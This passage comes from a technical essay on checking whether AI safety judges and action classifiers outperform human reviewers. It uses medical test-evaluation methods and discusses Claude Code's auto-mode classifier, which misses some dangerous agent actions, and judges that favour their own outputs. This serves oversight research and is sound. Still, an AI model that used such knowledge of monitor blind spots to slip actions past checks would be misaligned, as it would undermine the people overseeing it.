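
The FDA warns that different models of this kind can fit the data equally well but produce very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It recommends reporting the range of results from a variety of models and assumptions.

We can do this for the example in which the three raters agree on 610 replies and the judge disagrees with both people on 70. All five sets of assumptions below fit those counts exactly. "Extra shared errors" are the replies that two raters both get wrong, beyond the number expected if their errors were independent.

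| Extra shared errors, judge and each person | Extra shared errors, two people | Judge's accuracy | Each person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 15 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 30 | 0 | 85% | 80% |
| 45 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 30 | 93% | 75% |

The judge's lead over one person ranges from zero to 18 points. The fourth row is the most useful for an auditor because it shows how much copying would account for the whole lead. That much copying corresponds to a correlation of 0.28 between the judge's errors and a person's. Hossain and colleagues found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones on a safety dataset, which implies a correlation of about 0.27 between the judges' errors. If judges shared errors with people to the same extent, and people shared none with each other, the lead would almost disappear. The last row shows that the judge can still lead if people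 also share errors with each other.

Medical estimates can vary as much. In Lewis and Torgerson's tutorial, three tests on 200 subjects give an estimated disease prevalence of 18.3% if the tests are assumed to be independent, and 36.2% if two of them can share errors when the disease is present. Allowing for shared errors can also lower the estimate. Keter, Lynen and colleagues reanalysed tests for tuberculosis in children in *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (2023). Assuming independence, their model estimated a prevalence of 18.6%, which they considered unrealistic. Allowing for shared errors only among the children with tuberculosis did not solve the problem. When they also allowed for shared errors among the healthy children, the estimate fell to 1.1%.

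Lewis and Torgerson know of very few studies that have compared estimates made without true labels with the truth. In one such study, with 666 observations and three imperfect tests, a latent class model estimated the prevalence at 42% when it was 54%, and overestimated the accuracy of the tests.

### What it takes to model shared errors

Some latent class models allow for shared errors. A simple version adds a term for how much more often a pair of raters agree than they would if their errors were independent. Each term is another unknown, so estimating it requires another observed count. A complete version needs two terms for every pair of raters, one for unsafe items and one for safe items.

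| Design | Observed counts | Unknowns without shared errors | Counts left over | Terms needed for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, two sets of items | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Three raters, two sets | 14 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Four raters, one set | 15 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Three raters and two sets of items provide just enough counts to estimate accuracy, but only if the raters' error rates and shared errors are the same in both sets. With four raters and one set, the evaluator has to decide which pairs of raters do not share errors. Lewis and Torgerson recommend comparing how well many versions of the model fit the data. This can rule out some versions, but it cannot choose between those that fit equally well.

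Knowing why raters make errors can help an evaluator choose which shared errors to model. Two blood tests are more likely to share errors than a blood test and an examination of tissue. Similarly, two reviewers trained on the same guidelines probably share errors, as do two language models, so an evaluator should allow for both. Leaving out the term for errors shared by the judge and people is harder to justify, and doing so makes a judge that copies people look superior.

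An evaluator can also supply outside information as probabilities, which statisticians call priors. For example, past checks might suggest that reviewers pass between 85% and 95% of safe replies. Lewis and Torgerson stress that such figures need good evidence, since they can strongly influence the result.

### Latent class models and AI judges

Researchers have started to test latent class models on AI judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) studied a common case in which one model labels the same item several times. At Google, they had seven small and medium-sized models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. They then fitted a latent class model without using the human labels and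 compared its estimates with those labels.

The version that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. Its 95% intervals for how often a model accepted a wrong answer never contained the figure calculated from human labels. A model that misjudged an answer tended to misjudge it again, and the latent class model treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

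Zhang and Martinez added a term for how strongly a model's judgments of the same item correlate. With this term, the 95% intervals on the balanced test set contained the human-label figure 90% of the time, but the number of judgments needed per item rose from three to five. Four judgments give as many observed quantities as unknowns. That is necessary for a unique answer but not always sufficient, because Zhang and Martinez prove that two different answers can still fit the data equally well.

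Their correction accounts for one model repeating its own mistakes, but not for a judge repeating people's mistakes. It also works poorly for weak judges. The method recovered the correct labels better when a judge's *J* was larger, and it cannot estimate the share of correct answers if *J* is 0.

Other papers still assume that judges err independently. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* does so when it uses the Dawid–Skene model to measure how uncertain a panel's verdict is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the same model to two AI raters. With two raters and one set of items, the model has more unknowns than the ratings can determine, so the paper uses 400 human labels to set the starting values and adds priors that favour accurate raters. The estimated error rates depend partly on these starting values and priors.

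The labels may also be too crude for the quality they represent. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges' ratings, proves that when quality varies continuously but the Dawid–Skene model sorts items into a few classes, some accuracy is lost no matter how many items there are. "Unsafe" can be a matter of degree too, and raters may then make the same errors on borderline replies simply because they all find them hard.

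Evaluators who only want to know which of several chatbots is safest don't need to know how accurate the judge is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that one judge giving yes-or-no labels can rank the chatbots correctly, given enough replies, if it is better than chance and has the same error rates on each chatbot. The share of replies it flags is then (1 − specificity) + *pJ*, where *p* is the share that is truly unsafe and *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Because *J* is positive for a judge better than chance, the flagged share rises with *p*.

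They prove that this is no longer guaranteed with three or more rating levels, even with unlimited data. They therefore repeat the analysis under weaker and stronger assumptions about the judges' quality and check whether the ranking changes, which is close to what the FDA recommends. The ranking did not change on some datasets, such as SummEval, but it did on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. None of this would help a team compare its judge with people. The ranking can also be wrong if the judge is more lenient towards one of the chatbots, as language models sometimes are towards their own answers.

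A small number of true labels can improve an estimate more than a complicated model can. Zhang and Martinez show that with true labels for a randomly chosen subset, their method needs only two judgments per item and can work even with a judge that is wrong more often than right. For the judge that could be either 90% or 95% accurate, true labels on 300 random replies would give a margin of error of about three points, which is enough to tell the two apart.

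## Bring in evidence that neither the judge nor the panel controls

Ratings alone cannot separate a judge that corrects people's mistakes from one that repeats them. Outside evidence can, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed settling the same problem in medicine with a "fair umpire". This is a third source of evidence that can tell diseased cases from healthy ones and favours neither test, although it makes some mistakes. They give three principles:

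1. Look at the cases where the old and new tests disagree.
2. Settle those disagreements with an umpire that is fair, but not necessarily perfect.
3. Consider many kinds of evidence as umpires, including what happens to patients later, how they respond to treatment, what they were exposed to beforehand, and the results of other tests.

Latent tuberculosis is a good example, because this dormant infection causes no symptoms and no test can confirm it directly. The NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* describes the UK PREDICT study, which gave high-risk people the older skin test and two newer blood tests. The study judged the tests against who later developed active tuberculosis.

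Suppose 1,000 people test positive only on a blood test, another 1,000 test positive only on the skin test, and 12 of the first group and 4 of the second later fall ill. Most infected people never fall ill, so counting later illnesses misses most infections. But if it misses the same share in both groups, the first group contains three times as many infections as the second. The comparison would be biased if one test mainly detected old infections that seldom cause illness.

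The participants in PREDICT were not taking preventive treatment. If doctors had treated everyone with a positive blood test, they would have prevented some of the illness that could have shown the test was right.

### Why fairness matters more than accuracy

Suppose an AI judge and a human panel disagree on some yes-or-no items. The judge is right on *J* of them and the panel on *P*. An umpire is right on a share *u* of the items, whichever side is right. It therefore sides with the judge on *uJ* + (1 − *u*)*P* items and with the panel on *uP* + (1 − *u*)*J*. Subtracting gives

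judge's observed lead = (2*u* − 1) × (*J* − *P*).

As long as the umpire is right more than half the time, its mistakes shrink the lead but don't reverse it, except by chance. But an umpire that is more accurate when the judge is right than when the panel is right can give the judge a lead even if the two are equally accurate. The table shows the expected results for 100 disagreements.

| Judge is right on | Umpire's accuracy | Umpire sides with judge on |
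|---|---|---|
| 60 | Always right | 60 |
| 60 | 80%, whoever is right | 56 |
| 50 | 80%, whoever is right | 50 |
| 50 | 95% when the judge is right, 65% when the panel is | 65 |

The last umpire is also right 80% of the time overall, but it gives the judge a 30-item lead that doesn't exist.

Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* support the same conclusion. An imperfect standard strongly distorted the difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity only when its errors were closely correlated with one test's errors but not the other's. Odds ratios were more biased than differences, even when the errors were unrelated, so evaluators should report differences.

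The FDA is stricter, warning that an umpire that is not itself a reference standard provides little or no usable information about a new test's performance. That is good advice for estimating sensitivity and specificity, but it is too strict for deciding which of two raters is right more often, if the umpire is equally accurate whichever rater is right. An evaluator cannot confirm this condition from the umpire's verdicts alone, so they have to defend the assumption by explaining where the evidence came from.

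### The steps in replacing a standard

An umpire settles only part of the decision to replace a standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues, August 2026) reports that only 13 of 5,396 screened studies described ways to establish a new standard. The paper derives a four-step workflow from those 13 studies that can be adapted to AI judges.

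| Step in medicine | Equivalent for an AI judge |
|---|---|
| Define what the standard is for | Decide whether the judge will monitor live conversations, score a benchmark or do something else |
| Recognise that the current standard is imperfect | Find mistakes in the panel labels, for example on items with known answers |
| Compare the candidate tests | Put the judge's disagreements with the panel before a fair umpire |
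| Decide whether a new test would improve patient care | Decide whether the judge would improve oversight |

The second step is easy to skip. If a team cannot find any mistakes in its panel labels, it has no evidence that a better judge would have anything to correct.

Six of the 13 studies established standards for particular conditions, and five of those six combined several tests instead of making a single test the standard. White and colleagues call for formal guidance on when and how to replace a standard.

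### Where a safety team can find an umpire

| Evidence | Example | Could favour the judge if | Could favour the panel if |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer known by construction | A pharmacist writes correct dosing advice, then raises the dose to a dangerous level in half the copies | The judge saw similar edited texts in training | The pharmacist kept only the errors that colleagues could spot |
| A claim that someone can check | A reply says two medicines are safe together, and a pharmacist looks them up | The judge consulted the same reference work, including its errors | The panel consulted it |
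| A later outcome | An AI agent approves a payment, and bank records later show whether it was fraudulent | The company blocked payments that the panel flagged | The company blocked payments that the judge flagged |
| Experts with more time and information | A toxicologist spends an afternoon on instructions that the raters read in two minutes | The toxicologist reads the judge's explanation first | The toxicologist trained the panel |

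When a team constructs the test items, it knows the true label of every one, including those that the judge and panel both get wrong. It can therefore measure accuracy directly instead of looking only at disagreements. But planted errors may not resemble the errors chatbots make. For example, a judge that spots a tenfold overdose may still miss advice that is dangerous only for someone with liver disease.

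Checking claims works on real outputs, but only on some of them. If a team can check 40 of its 100 disagreements, the result applies only to those 40, because the judge may be better than people at assessing facts but worse at recognising when a user is in distress.

Later outcomes are not a fair test of the judge and the panel when someone acts on the ratings. If a company blocks every payment its panel flags, those payments cannot turn out to be fraudulent, so a judge that would have approved them looks right even when it was wrong. The company can avoid this by recording the judge's and the panel's ratings for a period without acting on either, but it should not do so where a missed case could seriously hurt someone.

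Outcomes can also be missing because nobody looked for them. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on software that suggests possible diagnoses and how urgently to seek care, examined nine studies of real users with a broad range of complaints. Seven recruited people at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from patient records, which leaves out anyone who never sought professional help. No study in the reviews it covers investigated even a random subset of the people whom the software had given low priority, although its most dangerous mistakes would be among them. A company that relies on user complaints also misses mistakes, because people who believe bad advice don't complain about it.

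The paper suggests that a panel of clinicians look back after a set period and decide what would have been appropriate. A safety team could similarly combine outcomes with expert judgment by following up a random sample of conversations that both the judge and the panel passed.

These sources suit questions of fact. For questions about a written policy, the independent evidence can be a ruling by the policy's author, and for questions about a group's opinions, it can be a larger sample of the group.

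### What 100 disagreements can show

Suppose a judge and a panel label 1,000 randomly chosen replies as safe or unsafe and disagree on 100. A trustworthy umpire sides with the judge on 60 of those and with the panel on 40.

The judge is then right on 20 more replies than the panel, so it is 2 percentage points more accurate. The 900 replies on which they agree don't affect this difference, because the judge and the panel are either both right or both wrong on each one.

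| Agreed replies that are wrong | Judge's accuracy | Panel's accuracy | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| 90 | 87% | 85% | 2 points |
| 300 | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| 900 | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

To allow for chance, let *b* be the disagreements the judge wins, *c* the ones the panel wins, and *N* the total number of replies. The 95% interval for the lead is approximately

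(*b* − *c*)/*N* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

Here that is 2 points ± 1.96, or roughly 0 to 4, so the evidence for the judge is suggestive but weak. An exact test of the 60–40 split gives p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The judge may be more accurate than the panel but less sensitive to unsafe replies. If the judge's 60 wins are all safe replies that the panel wrongly flagged, and the panel's 40 wins are all unsafe replies that the judge passed, the judge is more accurate overall but catches 40 fewer unsafe replies than the panel. The team should report the umpire's verdicts separately for safe and unsafe replies. Which kind of error matters more depends on the harm each one causes.

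### Why the FDA rejects discrepant resolution

The umpire's verdicts don't show how accurate the judge is. Some researchers have tried to estimate a new test's accuracy from such verdicts, a practice called discrepant resolution. They re-examine only the cases where the new and old tests disagree, change the old test's results where the umpire overrules them, and calculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the revised table.

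The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 cases, in which the judge and the panel disagree on nine. The true reference standard, which serves as the umpire here, matches the judge on eight of those cases and the panel on one.

| Judge | Panel label | Items before rewriting | Items after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Unsafe | 40 | 45 |
| Flags | Safe | 5 | 0 |
| Passes | Unsafe | 4 | 1 |
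| Passes | Safe | 171 | 174 |

The rewritten table gives the judge nearly perfect scores, all of them higher than the true ones.

| | Against the original panel labels | After rewriting | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Rewriting the table relies on the judge and panel being right whenever they agree, but they are both wrong on seven items, six of which are unsafe items that both pass. Nobody re-examines these items, so they count as successes in the rewritten table.

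The procedure also cannot lower the judge's score, because it can only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would settle four or five in the judge's favor on average, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98% without any evidence.

In the example, rewriting moves sensitivity further from the truth but moves specificity closer to it. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) explains that either the original or the rewritten figures can be closer to the truth, depending on how the old test's errors are distributed, so an evaluator who sees only the two tables cannot tell which to trust.

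### Does the umpire show how much better the judge is?

The FDA says that using a reference standard to resolve disagreements between two tests can show which test is right more often, but not "how much more". That seems to contradict the 2-point lead in the example of 1,000 replies.

"How much more" can mean a difference or a ratio. The disagreements alone are enough to find the difference. In the FDA's example, the judge is right in eight disagreements and the panel in one, so the judge is right on seven more of the 220 items, a lead of 3.2 percentage points. The full data confirm this, with 212 correct for the judge and 205 for the panel.

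The nine disputed items alone are not enough to find the ratio of the panel's mistakes to the judge's. On those items, the panel makes eight mistakes and the judge makes one, a ratio of eight to one. But they also share seven mistakes on other items, which brings the totals to 15 and 8, so the panel makes fewer than twice as many mistakes as the judge. The FDA is right to say in its appendix that the "relative magnitude" of the difference cannot be estimated this way.

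The evaluator also cannot calculate the size of the judge's lead in sensitivity. The umpire finds five unsafe items that only the judge caught and one that only the panel caught, so the judge caught four more. To get the difference in sensitivity, the evaluator has to divide four by the number of truly unsafe items. There are 51, which makes the difference 7.8 percentage points, but the evaluator does not know that total because it depends on items that nobody re-examined.

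The 3.2 points also apply only to this mix of items. A judge that leads on a set with many unsafe replies could fall behind on everyday conversations, where false alarms matter more to overall accuracy.

### Check some of the agreed items too

To estimate accuracy as well as the lead, the umpire has to examine some items on which the judge and panel agree. In the example of 1,000 replies, suppose the umpire checks a random 90 of the 900 replies on which they agreed and finds that both were wrong on nine. That is 10%, which suggests about 90 mistakes among all 900. The judge is then right on about 810 + 60 = 870 replies, or 87%, and the panel on about 810 + 40 = 850, or 85%.

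These accuracy levels are much less certain than the judge's lead over the panel. Even if the only source of error were chance in which 90 replies were chosen, the judge's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 91%, with the panel's two points lower in each case.

The umpire has examined 190 replies in total. If the team had chosen 190 of the 1,000 at random, only about 19 would have been disagreements, and the margin of error on the lead would have been about 4.5 points instead of 2. Checking every disagreement is therefore a good use of an expensive umpire, as long as the team weights the results correctly.

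Hawkins and colleagues show how to do this for sensitivity and specificity. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, a perfect umpire checks 200 from each of the four combinations of results.

| New test | Old test | Specimens | Truly positive among the 200 checked | Estimated true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
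| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test finds 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 positives, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Its sensitivity would have been only 90% if measured against the old test. By the paper's calculation, 800 checks give the same precision as about 1,450 checks on a random sample. Unlike most latent class models, the method doesn't assume that the two tests make independent errors.

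Sensitivity is harder to estimate when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose a judge and a panel both pass 900 replies, and the umpire checks 90 of them and finds none unsafe. At 95% confidence, as many as about 30 of the 900 could still be unsafe. If the judge caught 40 unsafe replies elsewhere and missed 10, its sensitivity would be 80% if none of the 900 were unsafe, but only 50% if 30 were. A team that wants to know what the judge and panel both miss should check mostly replies that both passed.

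### An AI system against radiologists

In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) used disagreements to compare an AI system with radiologists. They ran the system on 3,316 scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and compared its results with the original hospital reports. The results and reports disagreed on 95 scans. Two readers re-examined those scans, and a senior radiologist decided any case on which the readers differed.

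| | AI system | Hospital report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed embolisms | 23 | 60 |
| False alarms | 2 | 9 |
| Reported sensitivity | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Reported specificity | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The AI system made 25 mistakes and the radiologists made 69, so it was right on 44 more scans, a lead of 1.3 points. (The mistakes add up to 94, one fewer than the number of disagreements.)

Nobody re-examined the 3,221 scans on which the AI system and the radiologists agreed. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that shared mistakes would not have affected the comparison. They are right about the 1.3-point lead, but they calculated the sensitivities as if there were no shared mistakes. If the AI system and the radiologists had both missed an embolism on 2% of the scans they agreed were clear, the AI system's sensitivity would be about 90% and the radiologists' about 85%.

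A more serious concern is that the readers could see the AI system's output, which marked possible embolisms on the scan. Of the 60 embolisms that the radiologists had missed, 46 were in the smallest category, where the paper says that readers often disagree and overdiagnosis is common. A mark on the scan could persuade a reader that a doubtful spot was an embolism. The system's lead would disappear if the readers had wrongly sided with it on 22 scans. That is nearly half of those 46, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole lead, but an umpire who couldn't see the system's output would have removed the doubt.

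The result may not carry over to other hospitals. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Cheikh and colleagues, which tested the same system on 1,202 scans from three hospitals. The system had slightly higher sensitivity than the radiologists but raised many more false alarms, and based on the reported figures, the radiologists were about 2.4 points more accurate overall. The reader who settled those cases also saw the AI system's output, so seeing it does not guarantee that the AI will score higher than the radiologists.

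### How the judge's output gets into the standard

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. It arises when the result of the test being studied helps determine the "correct" answer. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) warns that experts may give that result too much weight and so overstate the test's accuracy.

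This can happen with an AI judge before anyone calls in an umpire. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 replies and reviewers then check them. The judge gets 850 right, and the reviewers fix 60 of its 150 mistakes but leave the other 90. The finished labels match the judge's on 940 replies, so it scores 94% although it is only 85% accurate. An equally accurate rater whose mistakes were unrelated to the judge's would score about 79% against the same labels.

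An umpire that reads the judge's explanation can become biased in a similar way, because a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong label. A related AI model is likely to make the same mistakes as the judge even without reading the explanation. Kohli found that choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent this. Running the judge again or asking the same panel to reconsider doesn't provide an independent check either.

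In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 medical studies from 2012 to 2022 in which experts decided who had a disease. In 18% of them, the experts saw the result of the test being evaluated. Most of those studies compared a new test with one it might replace, which is where favouring the new test does the most harm.

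There is a reasonable argument for showing experts the result. They make better decisions with more information, and they may misdiagnose some patients without a useful result. An AI judge might likewise notice something an expert could overlook, such as two harmless-looking steps in a set of instructions that together produce a toxic gas. Kellerhuis and colleagues accept that either problem could be worse in a given study, but recommend withholding the result as the cautious choice.

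Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding. The experts first decide without the result, then see it and decide again, and the researchers record both decisions. Only two of the 81 studies in their review did this. The planners of *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, considered staged approaches but judged them impractical at that scale. Staged approaches are more practical for a safety team whose umpire examines 190 replies instead of 1,000.

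If the judge's lead appears only at the second stage, its explanations may have revealed real dangers or misled the experts. The team can test this by pairing some items that have known answers with wrong explanations, and counting how often the experts abandon a correct decision.

### Rules for a fair umpire

The simplest rule is to give the umpire the reply, the policy and the relevant evidence, but neither side's label. Several others follow from the ways umpires become unfair:

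- **Mix agreed items with disputed ones.** An umpire who knows that every item is disputed can work out the judge's label from the panel's. The random sample of agreed items that the team needs anyway will hide which are which.
- **Choose people who took no part in either side's ratings.** Someone who trained the panel may share its mistakes, and an expert who consults a chatbot may pick up the judge's.
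- **Fix the procedure before looking at the judge's results.** If the team searches for more evidence only when the judge flags something, it will find support for the judge's correct warnings but not for the panel's.
- **Present both sides equally if the umpire needs arguments.** The team can supply a case for each label, in the same format and random order, without saying who made it.
- **Collect independent decisions before any discussion.** One confident expert may sway the others. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 33% of studies kept the experts' decisions independent throughout, and another 11% had them discuss only the cases on which they had disagreed. In 21%, the method was unclear or missing.
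- **Give some items to two separate groups of experts.** *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, divided its patients between two panels of three experts and gave 20 patients to both, to measure how well the panels agreed.

The umpire should also be able to mark a case as uncertain. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that only about 5% of studies recorded how sure the experts were, and they strongly advise against dropping cases that experts disagree on.

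Undecided cases need not prevent a conclusion. Suppose the umpire sides with the judge on 55 of the 100 disputed replies and with the panel on 35, and cannot decide the other 10. Over the full 1,000 replies, the judge leads by 1 percentage point if the panel was right on all 10 undecided replies, and by 3 if the judge was. The team can report that range, plus a margin for chance.

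## Check whether a better rater would be a better overseer

Suppose outside evidence shows that an AI judge flags 95% of unsafe conversations and passes 98% of safe ones, while a company's human reviewers flag 85% and pass 99.5%. The judge is more accurate on a benchmark where half the conversations are unsafe, but the reviewers are more accurate on 100,000 real conversations, of which 100 are unsafe.

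| | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on real conversations | Unsafe ones caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 96.5% | 98.0% | 95 of 100 | About 2,000 |
| People | 92.3% | 99.5% | 85 of 100 | About 500 |

Nearly all the real conversations are safe, so accuracy on them mostly measures false alarms, and people raise fewer than the judge does. With these error rates, the judge is more accurate only if more than 13% of conversations are unsafe. Higher accuracy on real conversations doesn't make people the better overseers either, because a rater that marked every conversation safe would score 99.9%.

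Test sets often contain a larger share of unsafe items than real use does, because a random sample would contain hardly any. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that OpenAI uses to find misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The test set for these judges gave extra weight to problem cases, and GPT-5 got a higher F1 score on it than two older models. F1 can also change with the mix of cases. In the example above, the judge has a higher F1 than people on the benchmark (0.96 against 0.92) but a lower one on real conversations (0.09 against 0.25).

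An evaluator can avoid this by measuring sensitivity and specificity on the test set, then using them to estimate catches and false alarms for the mix of safe and unsafe items expected in real use. This works only if the unsafe items in the test are about as hard to spot as those in real use.

### What each mistake costs

In the example, the judge catches ten more unsafe conversations than people do and raises about 1,500 more false alarms, or 150 for each extra catch. The company should prefer the judge if missing an unsafe conversation is more than 150 times as bad as a false alarm. For any judge that is more sensitive but less specific than people, the break-even ratio is

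(people's specificity − judge's specificity) × safe share / ((judge's sensitivity − people's sensitivity) × unsafe share).

| Unsafe share of conversations | The judge is better if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 false alarms |
| 10% | 1.4 false alarms |
| 1% | 15 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 150 false alarms |

If a false alarm takes only two minutes of a reviewer's time, each extra catch at the lowest rate takes five hours of work. That is a small amount of work to catch a conversation that could have helped someone make a weapon, but a lot to catch a mild insult. A false alarm is much worse if it suspends an innocent user's account. A company should therefore work out the ratio separately for each kind of harm.

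Developers can often reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines the actions the first stage flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
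|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Among 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, adding the second stage would remove about 8,100 false alarms but let through ten more dangerous actions. The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than reading every command carefully.

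### Set a margin before claiming a match

A company may want to claim only that its judge matches people, since the judge is cheaper. Failing to find a difference between them is not enough to support that claim, just as it is not enough when an AI system replaces a human reader.

The evaluator first has to set a margin, here the largest difference in accuracy that would be unimportant. A margin allows two kinds of claim:

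- **Non-inferiority:** the judge is not worse than people by more than the margin. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy minus people's must lie entirely above minus the margin.
- **Equivalence:** the judge is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. The interval must lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

A company usually needs only non-inferiority, since it would also accept a better judge. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies with 100 disagreements, the interval for the judge's lead ran from about 0 to 4 points. With a 2-point margin, that establishes non-inferiority but not equivalence.

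To plan such a study, the evaluator needs a guess at how often the judge and people will disagree. Suppose they label the same items safe or unsafe, are in fact equally accurate, and disagree on a share *d*. For an 80% chance of establishing non-inferiority, the number of items needed is about

*N* = 7.85 × *d* / margin².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For equivalence it rises to about 10.5, because chance could push the interval past either limit. These are the numbers for a 2-point margin:

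| Items on which judge and people disagree | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 1,310 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 2,630 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 5,250 |

A judge that is really one point worse than people is still within the margin, but showing this would take about 7,800 items if the judge and people disagree on 10% of them. The evaluator also needs a true label for every disagreement, or an umpire accurate enough to replace those labels.

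When unsafe items are rare, the evaluator should set separate margins for sensitivity and specificity, because a judge that labeled every item safe could count as non-inferior on overall accuracy. For sensitivity, *N* is the number of unsafe items. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 1,960 unsafe ones would take nearly two million randomly chosen conversations. Most teams will have to collect unsafe examples in other ways, such as asking testers to provoke unsafe responses, or accept a wider margin.

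Margins can also add up. If a company replaces its judge five times and allows each new one to be up to 2 points worse than the last, the final judge could be 10 points worse than people. The company should compare each new judge with people, not only with the previous one.

Even strong evidence that an AI judge matches human raters means little if those raters were poor. RAND, a research organisation, reports that its best automated grader with a single scoring rubric did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and in some cases better. This does not show that the grader could replace an expert.

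### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the classifier "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested. The claim is about approving an agent's actions, which is a different job from grading a chatbot's replies.

The main evidence is a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

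| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. No reasonable margin or sampling error could close a gap that large. But the comparison covers only sensitivity. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers.

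The people in the study may also have been less careful than a programmer protecting a live database, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. They are a reasonable choice for Anthropic's purpose, which was to compare the classifier with an average user who clicks through prompts. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

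Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. This comparison comes closer to measuring whether oversight prevents harm. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users of the classifier may have been doing different work from other users.

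### People get tired and have limited time

In the tester study, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may be a selection effect, because people who click quickly see more requests. Fatigue is also a plausible cause, and a benchmark on which people label a few dozen items at their own pace would not reveal it.

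Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. People may pay more attention when a system asks them less often and about something more substantial. If so, a company could improve human oversight by changing what it asks people to review.

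Volume is a harder limit. At one minute each, reading 100,000 conversations would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. Companies therefore have people read only a sample, so for most conversations the alternative to an AI judge may be no review at all.

Human raters also struggle with long rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, by two researchers at Cisco, argues that people can't hold in mind definitions detailed enough to cover unusual cases, so they fall back on intuition. An AI judge can reread the full definition for every item. This is an advantage when labels stand for a written policy, and it grows as the policy gets longer.

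### Judges can react to wording that has nothing to do with safety

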